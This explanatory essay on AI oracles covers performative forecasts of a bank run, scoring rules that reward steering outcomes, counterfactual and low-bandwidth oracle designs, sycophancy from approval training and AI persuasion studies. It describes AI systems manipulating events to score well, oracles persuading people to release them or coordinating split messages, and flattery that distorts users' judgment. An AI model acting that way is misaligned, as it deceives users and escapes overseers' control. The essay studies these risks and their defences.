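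Newer models appear to produce better written plans, though the improvement has not been steady. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations* summarises a virology trial from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Participants' protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the later Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, the newest of the three. No one using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. Because Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, some of these differences may come from chance or from who took part.

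In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described a defensive exercise that tested whether a model can make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with doctoral-level training each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. The exercise can't measure how much the model helped, because there were only five teams and all of them used it. Still, seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model.

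### When the person breaks the chain

A plan works as an action by proxy when the person following it is willing and able to do every step, and can get help with whatever the plan left out. The treasurer meets these conditions because selling bonds is routine, the treasurer can see at once whether a sale has gone through, and the bank already has the necessary accounts and contacts. If the treasurer trusts the plan, the bank will sell almost exactly what it would have sold if a program had executed the order. Most of the novices in the laboratory were willing but unable, so they could have failed even with a sound plan.

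In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), experts and novices each made 280 attempts to carry out 24 requests for human help with robot failures, all written by language models. The experts succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and the novices in 57.5%. Both groups worked from the same requests, so the 16.4-point gap comes from what the experts already knew. Requests written by people also left out things that novices needed.

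A person who wants to do harm won't refuse to carry out a harmful plan, so their lack of skill provides some protection against misuse. Skill helps when the plan itself is bad, because a competent person can catch its faults if they look for them. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 tended to give overly optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles until users challenged it, after which it readily revised the plans. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried forward errors that were sometimes off by a factor of ten or more. Such an error wastes a season if the plan is to protect crops, but may prevent an attack if the plan is to hurt people.

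Making a model more accurate therefore removes errors that would hinder dishonest users as well as errors that would harm honest ones. Better troubleshooting also helps both groups, because complex work rarely succeeds at the first attempt. Written tests suggest that models are already good at troubleshooting. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the best model in an earlier test answered 43.8% of specialised questions about laboratory problems correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own fields. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the test.

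Finding a fault in a procedure is easier than correcting it, for models as well as people. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that classifies errors in laboratory protocols correctly 76.8% of the time, but scores only 55.5 out of 100 for its repairs. The system improved on both measures by keeping lessons from earlier troubleshooting, and developers can add this kind of memory without training a new model. These tests all use written descriptions of a problem, whereas a novice at a bench first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

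A person may no longer need manual skill for some work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory's robots and instruments, while researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Someone with access to equipment like this can have machines carry out many of the difficult steps in a plan. Few people have such access today, and the equipment's owners can restrict it, so putting safeguards on the equipment is better than relying on the user's lack of skill.

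The failures of novices in 2025 are therefore weak evidence that novices will keep failing. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. But the trial also gives reason to doubt that written test scores translate directly into success in the lab. A developer who wants to rely on users being unable to carry out a plan would have to repeat this kind of trial with current models, and with people who have had more than the four hours of training these participants received.

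Refusal could last longer, because it can be easier to judge a plan than to produce one. The treasurer may be unable to devise the best sequence of sales and still see that the plan would leave the bank without cash on Monday. But people can't reliably judge a plan by how it reads. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), people already had trouble telling a chatbot's replies to patients from those of health professionals. As models improve, people will also use them for work they couldn't have done alone, as most of the biologists in the crop exercise did, and they may not recognise a faulty plan for such work.

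## Predictions that change their own outcome

In the fifth request, the bank treasurer asks how likely a run on the bank is before the end of the month. The answer contains no order or plan, but a treasurer who reads "40%" may borrow cash in advance, which makes a run less likely. If a newspaper prints the figure, depositors may hurry to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Either way, the forecast changes the chance that it reports. Researchers call this performative prediction.

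In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In 1954, Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Their proofs don't provide a way to find such a forecast, and there may be more than one.

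A prediction can make its own outcome more likely or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of a traffic jam can make the jam less likely, because drivers avoid the road.

On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter warning regulators that IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, might fail. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on July 11. IndyMac's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed the letter for the run. The timing supports this, but the bank was already in serious trouble, and the Treasury's inspector general later attributed its failure mainly to its risky mortgage business. The letter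 probably made the run happen sooner, but nobody can tell how much it changed the chance of a run without knowing what depositors would otherwise have done.

### Correct forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Ordinarily, a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. When forecasts are performative, each possible forecast leads to a somewhat different world, so "the best forecast" can mean two things. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if, in the world it brings about, no other forecast would fit better. They call it performatively optimal if it fits that world better than any other forecast would fit the world that the other forecast would bring about.

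A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, and so stable, because the extra 25 points raise the chance from 70% to 75%. Its average squared error, a common penalty where lower is better, is 0.1875.

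The optimal forecast, 83.3%, does slightly better. It raises the chance of heads only to 76.7%, so it is wrong by more than six points, but its average squared error is 0.1833. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

Developers often retrain a model when its predictions stop matching reality. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. Their experiments used a real data set but simulated people's reactions to the predictions.

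### A bank run with three correct forecasts

If people react strongly, several forecasts may be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose that the chance of a run, once the newspaper has published a forecast p, is

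f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 0%, the chance of a run is 5%, and if it publishes 100%, the chance is 95%. In between, the chance rises slowly, then steeply around the middle, then slowly again. This could happen if a low forecast worries few people and a high one already frightens almost everyone who would ever leave.

A forecast is a fixed point if it comes out correct once people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. Subtracting p from both sides and factoring gives

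(p − 0.5)(1.8p² − 1.8p + 0.1) = 0

The solutions are p = 0.5 and p = (1.8 ± √2.52)/3.6, or about 0.059 and 0.941. The newspaper can therefore correctly predict a 6%, 50% or 94% chance of a run.

A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0. The expected score here is f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p).

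| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 5.3% | −0.212 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | −0.224 |
| 20% | 14.4% | −0.422 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.693 |
| 80% | 85.6% | −0.422 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | −0.224 |
| 96.6% | 94.7% | −0.212 |

The forecasts of 6% and 94% are both perfectly calibrated. If the newspaper published either one about many such banks, the share that suffered a run would match it. They also earn the same expected score, because they are equally far from 50%. Nobody checking the newspaper's record could fault either policy for inaccuracy, but the bank would probably survive if the newspaper published 6% and fail if it published 94%.

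A forecaster that knows the curve and has to publish one correct number therefore has to choose an outcome. It can't honestly publish 20% or 80%, but it could honestly publish any of the three correct numbers. This is true even if the forecaster isn't trying to save or ruin the bank. It might simply publish the first solution its calculation finds, and whether depositors lose their money would still depend on which solution that was.

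This situation arises only when people react strongly to the forecast. If 0.9 in the formula were 0.5, a one-point change in the forecast would never move the chance of a run by more than 0.75 points, and the only fixed point would be about 5.4%, so an honest forecaster would have only one forecast to give. Most forecasts probably have much less influence than this, since few people see them or act on them. But an oracle that many people trust would have more influence than most forecasters have now, and bank runs depend heavily on what depositors expect one another to do.

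### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other report. The logarithmic score and the Brier score, which is based on squared error, are both strictly proper. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a simple model to show that when the forecast does affect the event, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

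Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one correct forecast in which some incorrect forecast scores better. They also showed that if the reaction curve varies smoothly and isn't specially arranged, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly at 0% or 100%.

The newspaper gets its best logarithmic score by publishing either 3.4% or 96.6%. The actual chance would then be 5.3% or 94.7%, respectively. As with the coin, a small exaggeration makes the outcome easier to predict. The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the best low forecast is about 1.4%, and the actual chance would then be about 5.1%, more than three times as high.

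Even a forecaster that limited itself to correct forecasts would still prefer some to others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest. Here, 6% and 94% tie only because the curve is symmetric. If the lowest and highest fixed points were 10% and 97%, their expected scores would be about −0.33 and −0.13, and a forecaster that maximised its score would choose the near-certain run. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that trying to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even if it doesn't end at a fixed point.

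Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error of the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily small, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. These rules have to treat some errors as vastly more important than others. The researchers compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds, and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, using a version of the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities in straight-line distance.

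These results apply to a forecaster that compares possible forecasts by the scores they would earn, taking into account each forecast's effect on the event. A system trained differently may not do this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures lead to correct forecasts instead, because each adjustment treats the current state of the world as given. Suppose the newspaper starts at 40% and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the chance of a run that the last forecast produced. It will publish 37%, 32%, 27% and so on until it settles near 6%. If it starts at 60%, it will settle near 94%. The starting number determines whether a run is likely, even though the procedure isn't designed to cause one.

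Finding correct forecasts is easier than Morgenstern feared. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated predictions however people react, even if a small change in the forecast makes their reactions jump. The forecaster may have to randomise. In Perdomo's example, if the forecast is 50% or less, the event is one percentage point more likely than forecast, and if the forecast is higher, the event is one point less likely. No single number is correct, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average.

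That forecaster also has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could get here. A forecast of 0% would give the event a 1% chance of happening, with an average squared error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as describe them, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues regard incentives to steer as a safety problem. They disagree about what a forecaster is for, which mathematics can't settle. If the event is catching a disease, a forecast of 0% is welcome because it makes the disease rare. But a squared-error penalty would reward a forecast of 100% equally, and that forecast would make the disease almost universal.

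### Ways to avoid the choice

Suppose the chance of a run would be 30% if the newspaper published nothing. The newspaper could instead truthfully publish 6% and make the bank much safer. If readers expect a weekly forecast, its absence may also alarm them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, therefore treats a refusal to answer as another answer, with its own effect on people.

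Giving the forecast only to the treasurer is more promising, because depositors can't react to a number they never see. But the treasurer can still react, and is probably asking for the forecast so that they can. Forecasters of Covid-19 cases have instead tried predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could make much difference. This wouldn't help much with a bank run, since depositors can move their money within minutes.

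The newspaper could instead publish the whole curve, showing readers how the chance of a run depends on the forecast. This would be accurate and wouldn't favour any of the three fixed points. However, the curve describes how people react to a single published number, and they may react differently to a curve. Depositors would learn that their money is safe if everyone else stays calm, but they would have to guess whether everyone else will. The forecaster would also need to predict how depositors react to the curve.

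Conditional forecasts are a more practical version of this idea. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In the paper's simplified model, no unconditional forecast can be correct, but the forecaster can still correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

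Boeken and colleagues proved that this works reliably only if the forecast has no influence on the outcome except through the condition. A newspaper might report a 2% chance of a bank run if the central bank guarantees deposits and 40% if it doesn't. If only the central bank reacts to the forecast, both numbers can be correct whatever it decides. If depositors read the second number and panic before the central bank decides, the forecast is performative again.

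Conditional forecasts also give a forecaster a new way to influence events. Suppose the treasurer asks how likely the bank is to raise enough cash by selling bonds or by borrowing, and will choose whichever is more likely to work. The true chances are 50% for selling and 25% for borrowing. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the treasurer will sell, and the forecaster's expected squared error will be 0.25. If it falsely says that selling has only a 20% chance, the treasurer will borrow, and the expected error will fall to about 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The false forecast is never scored, since the bank never tries selling. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule removes the problem in general.

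There are ways around this result, but each needs something that may be hard to get:

- The treasurer can reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, if the treasurer can express what the bank wants as a number.
- The treasurer can estimate how far the forecasts were from the true frequencies and penalise only that gap. This takes several comparable cases for each action, and a bank doesn't face the same crisis several times.
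- The treasurer can ask two or more forecasters and score each by how much better it did than the others. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved that they then gain nothing by steering the treasurer, because an easier event helps all of them equally.

Hudson's method doesn't require anyone to write down what the bank values. In simulations of a simple environment, it also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters of bank runs don't know them.

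The newspaper might instead ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The counterfactual oracle, a design meant to remove any incentive to influence readers, answers this kind of question. If the answer is 30%, the newspaper can publish it without choosing among the fixed points, but once people read it, the chance of a run falls to about 24%. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong situation to forecast, because the person asking always knew that they would read the answer. A reader who understands this can still use the number as a baseline. However, the number is least accurate as a prediction of what will happen when forecasts have the most influence, which is also when the choice between fixed points matters most.

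Heitzig proposes fixing a rule in advance and letting the forecaster report a range instead of one number. The rule selects the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct if readers act on any part of it. For a curve like the bank's, the smallest such interval runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. This assumes that readers never react to a range in a way they wouldn't react to some individual number in it. With a baseline of 30%, the newspaper would publish "between 6% and 30%".

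The system then has no discretion over the result, but a very small difference in the baseline can change the result substantially. A baseline of 49% gives a range from 6% to 49%, while a baseline of 51% gives one from 51% to 94%. The newspaper always publishes something, so it would have to estimate this baseline without observing it. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point. It would give a range from 6% to 94%, which favours no outcome and gives the treasurer almost no information.

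A simpler rule would be to publish the correct forecast under which a run is least likely, and Scientist AI would allow audited code outside the predictor to break ties in roughly this way. In the bank example, the newspaper would publish 6%. Most people would probably prefer this, but it means deciding openly that the forecast should help the bank survive. If the curve is wrong, depositors who believed the forecast could also lose money in a run that the newspaper had called unlikely. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi and colleagues (2025) argue that performative systems give developers, deployers and regulators new responsibilities. Choosing this rule would be one of them, and depositors could at least read the rule and object before the newspaper published a forecast.

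## Answers selected for their effects

A thermometer reading of 39 degrees may lead a parent to take a child to the doctor, but the reading wasn't chosen for that effect. A newspaper website may try twenty headlines on the same story and keep the one that gets the most clicks. That headline may be as accurate as the other nineteen, but the website chose it for its effect on readers.

Training selects an oracle's forecasts for their effects if it would have favoured a different forecast had people reacted differently, while the oracle's information about the bank stayed the same. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having a plan.

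### Drawing the incentive to influence

Developers can look for this problem before training a system, using a method from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019). A causal influence diagram shows a decision as a rectangle, the reward that the system maximises as an octagon, and everything else as rounded shapes. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

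The diagram for a question-answering system has four shapes: the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. Arrows connect them as follows:

- The query leads to the answer, because the system sees the question before it responds.
- The answer leads to the world, because people read it and act on it.
- The query, the answer and the world all lead to the reward, because whether an answer is correct depends on what somebody asked, what the system answered and what then happened.

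An answer can therefore raise the system's reward in two ways. It can describe the world more accurately, or it can change what happens so that the answer becomes correct. The second way gives it an incentive to influence events, because the system can meet its objective better by changing the world than by describing it.

In the 2019 paper, a system has an "intervention incentive" on some part of the diagram if also controlling that part could increase its expected reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward, after removing any arrows that give the system useless information. The world has an arrow directly to the reward, so it meets the condition. The diagram alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is. If nobody acts on the answers, the arrow from the answer to the world has no effect.

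This definition also picks out some harmless cases. A weather forecaster would score better if it could control the rain, so the definition gives it an incentive to control the rain, even though no forecast affects the rain. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises the definition for including things a system can't achieve. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the system's decision can affect the reward by changing the part in question. The paper's example is a system that chooses posts to get clicks. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but the system could also show polarising posts that change the user's opinions and make the clicks more predictable.

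The narrower test keeps the answer fixed but scores it in the world that a different answer would have brought about. For example, the newspaper's forecast of a 3.4% chance of a bank run has an expected logarithmic score of −0.212 in the world that it brings about, but −1.71 in the world that a forecast of 50% would have brought about. The newspaper's score therefore depends on how its forecast affects depositors, whereas the weather forecaster's score would be the same in either world.

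### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two designs for dealing with this incentive. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

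1. The treasurer asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether a run will happen this month.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw determines whether to erase it.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the treasurer read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated scorer waits until the end of the month and rewards the oracle for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule.

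Suppose the draw erases 1% of answers. The expected reward for any answer is then

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (its expected score if nobody reads it)

If the chance of a run is 30% when nobody reads a forecast, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of −0.611 in the erased cases, or −0.0061 overall. The 3.4% forecast that suited the newspaper would score −1.039 in the erased cases, or −0.0104 overall. The oracle therefore does best by answering 30%. The small erasure rate shrinks every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

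The oracle also gains nothing by giving an answer that would persuade the treasurer to release it, because the treasurer sees an answer only when the reward is already zero. In the diagram, no path leads from the answer through the world to the reward.

At this rate, a treasurer who asks one question a week loses an answer about once every two years. The drawback is greater in training, because the oracle learns only from erased answers, and collecting 500 of them would take about 50,000 questions. However, a developer could erase answers far more often during training than in use.

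Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions, but not on the ones people read. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and when people read that prediction, the company made 7.8. A prediction that people read would have had to be 10.5 to come true.

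The design assumes that the oracle can't influence the random draw or corrupt the scorer, and that it has nothing to gain once its episode is over. The design also needs questions that somebody can settle without reading the oracle's answer. If a hospital asks whether a new treatment works, it has to test the treatment even when the draw erases the answer. The design is least useful for step-by-step plans, which are the answers that most resemble actions. To find out whether the treasurer's plan for selling the bonds was good, somebody would have to carry it out, and a person can't do that without reading it.

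The protection can also fail if the user is impatient. A treasurer whose answer has just been erased will be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle can foresee this, it has to predict an outcome in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and this brings back the influence that the design was meant to exclude.

Even when the design works as intended, it removes only the oracle's incentive to choose a harmful answer. An honest answer can still change what depositors do.

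### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle limits what an answer can contain:

1. People write a list of permitted answers, each of which they believe is safe to read.
2. The oracle picks one of them.
3. People read the answer, act on it and see what happens.
4. They reward the oracle for that result and end the episode before they ask anything else.

The treasurer might list four bonds and ask which will gain the most over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward based on rank, so the oracle would get 1 for naming the best bond, 2/3 for the second best, 1/3 for the third and 0 for the worst. People read the answer and the outcome affects the reward, so the oracle could still increase its reward by choosing an answer that influences the outcome. The design relies on the answer being too short to carry a dangerous message.

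Information theory measures that room in bits. A choice among *m* options carries at most log₂ *m* bits, so a choice among four carries at most 2 bits, and 20 such choices carry at most 40. Forty bits is five characters of ordinary computer text, enough for a weak password but not for an argument. Yet 20 answers can form about 1.1 trillion different sequences, so a developer who has checked that each answer is safe hasn't checked all the combinations.

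Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how combining short answers could become dangerous. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both of them released. A single oracle could also spread such a message across several answers if its reward depends on them together, so each reward must depend on only one answer.

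The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure the answer's effect. A one-bit choice between "sell" and "hold" may move 20 million. If the oracle names one of four banks as the next to fail, the answer is two bits long and could close the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. The question about bonds passes this test if the treasurer's purchases are too small to affect which bond gains the most.

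The list excludes explanations, plans and any answer that nobody thought to include, but this oracle can handle questions whose answers no machine could score. A foundation could ask which of several research projects is the most promising, fund that project and one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this assessment to be entirely subjective. But an oracle rewarded this way can also do well by choosing projects that merely impress their assessors.

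### Training on people's approval

Commercial chatbots have neither of these protections. Their developers usually train them partly on ratings, making highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The raters may be paid workers, users or other models. When the rater is a person, the reward depends partly on how the answer affects that person's beliefs, so an answer can earn a high rating by being good or by making the rater think it is.

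Suppose the treasurer mentions preferring to sell bonds and asks whether that is wise. The chatbot agrees warmly, and the treasurer clicks the thumbs-up button. That approval enters the training data before anyone can see whether the bank runs short of cash the following week.

This kind of feedback probably contributed to a bad update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The version OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

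Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the model because of their positive response, so user approval helped the model pass its review after probably helping to distort its training. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

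In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only weak support in three collections of human ratings for the idea that people simply prefer flattery and that training passes this preference on to models. In a collection from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Agreeing with a user is also often correct, because many users' claims are true.

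The gap depended heavily on the raters and what they were asked to judge. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore change how much flattery its training rewards by changing the raters and their instructions.

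Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of undue agreement. When they trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The last test involved no training, so selection for approval can't fully explain how a model behaves in a particular conversation.

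### What flattery does to users

The resulting flattery is widespread. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

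Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not reduce the effects. People also trusted the flattering replies more and considered them better, so training a model on people's ratings would tend to produce more of them.

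The experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, so they can't show whether people would have judged better with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a no-advice group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people economic and social decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to a chatbot.

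In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, a chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed expected AI advice to push them further apart. This is probably because even slanted advice contained useful information, and people who expected the slant adjusted for it. The effect was weaker when the chatbot was prompted to be more flattering, but even then people's choices weren't significantly further apart than when they decided alone.

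Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. This differs from what Cheng and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies tested different ranges of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared a model about as flattering as commercial ones with a less flattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann started near the commercial level and added more. People may want some flattery but not an unlimited amount, in which case training on their approval would make models more flattering only up to the amount they want. Even that much flattery can do harm. The topic may also matter, since a person deciding how to invest has less reason to resist correction than one who has just quarrelled with a friend.

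### Training for persuasion

Approval only indirectly measures an answer's effect on someone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) selected answers directly for how much they changed people's minds. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

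For one method, the researchers trained a separate reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation, this added 2.32 points to the shift in opinion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

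A second method trained the models to imitate conversations that had proved persuasive. It had no clear effect on persuasion, and accuracy rose by 4.89 points. Training on persuasive material therefore doesn't have to make a model less truthful. In this experiment, accuracy fell when the system chose each reply for its predicted effect on the reader.

Accuracy fell further in other comparisons. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI didn't disclose how it had changed the model's training, so nobody outside the company can say which change was responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 9.4 points and 16%.

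The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims, true or false, and the methods that produced more claims tended to make them less accurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to make information up made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. Selecting answers for one effect can therefore reduce their accuracy without selecting for falsehood, and a developer who looks only for deliberate deception could miss this.

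*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments that matched AI systems against skilled persuaders. The AI moved opinions 4.1 points more than elite debaters, including world champions, who had practised against it and studied its replies. It also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders made more false claims.

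In one of these experiments, the AI normally sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, as if a person were typing, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Those debaters were some of the best people available, and they still moved opinions by 9.7 points. A low-bandwidth oracle would have far less room to write than this, but limiting the length of a chatbot's replies would still leave them able to change people's opinions considerably.

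In all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade people, so the results show what a model can do when somebody wants to change people's minds. They don't establish that ordinary training gives a model that aim. The AI's average effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

### Is selection for approval a way of steering the world?

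Training that rewards a model for pleasing its readers is at least selecting for changes in those readers. The treasurer's opinion is part of the world, and the treasurer also sells the bonds, so on this view it matters little that the reward arrives before the sale. Training that favours answers people like will change what people do, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a small bias in advice could have large effects.

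The opposing view is that this selection is too short-term to count as steering. A rater scores an answer within minutes, so the score can't depend on whether the bank later sold its bonds or what happened to it afterwards. Such training can teach a model to flatter, but it doesn't reward the model for any effect on the world beyond the rater's good opinion. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on the same short-term focus when they require that the reward for each answer be determined separately. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments and the converging choices that Conlon and Schwardmann observed also count against the idea that each conversation pushes people steadily in one direction.

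Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how the answer can depend on the length of the relationship. In the model, a person follows an oracle's advice some fraction of the time, ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the fraction becomes

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message encourages reliance. Suppose the treasurer follows the advice 20% of the time, reliance fades by 5% a round, and each flattering message closes 10% of the gap between current and complete reliance. The treasurer will follow the advice 27% of the time after one round and 33% after two, and the figure will approach 67% if the flattery continues.

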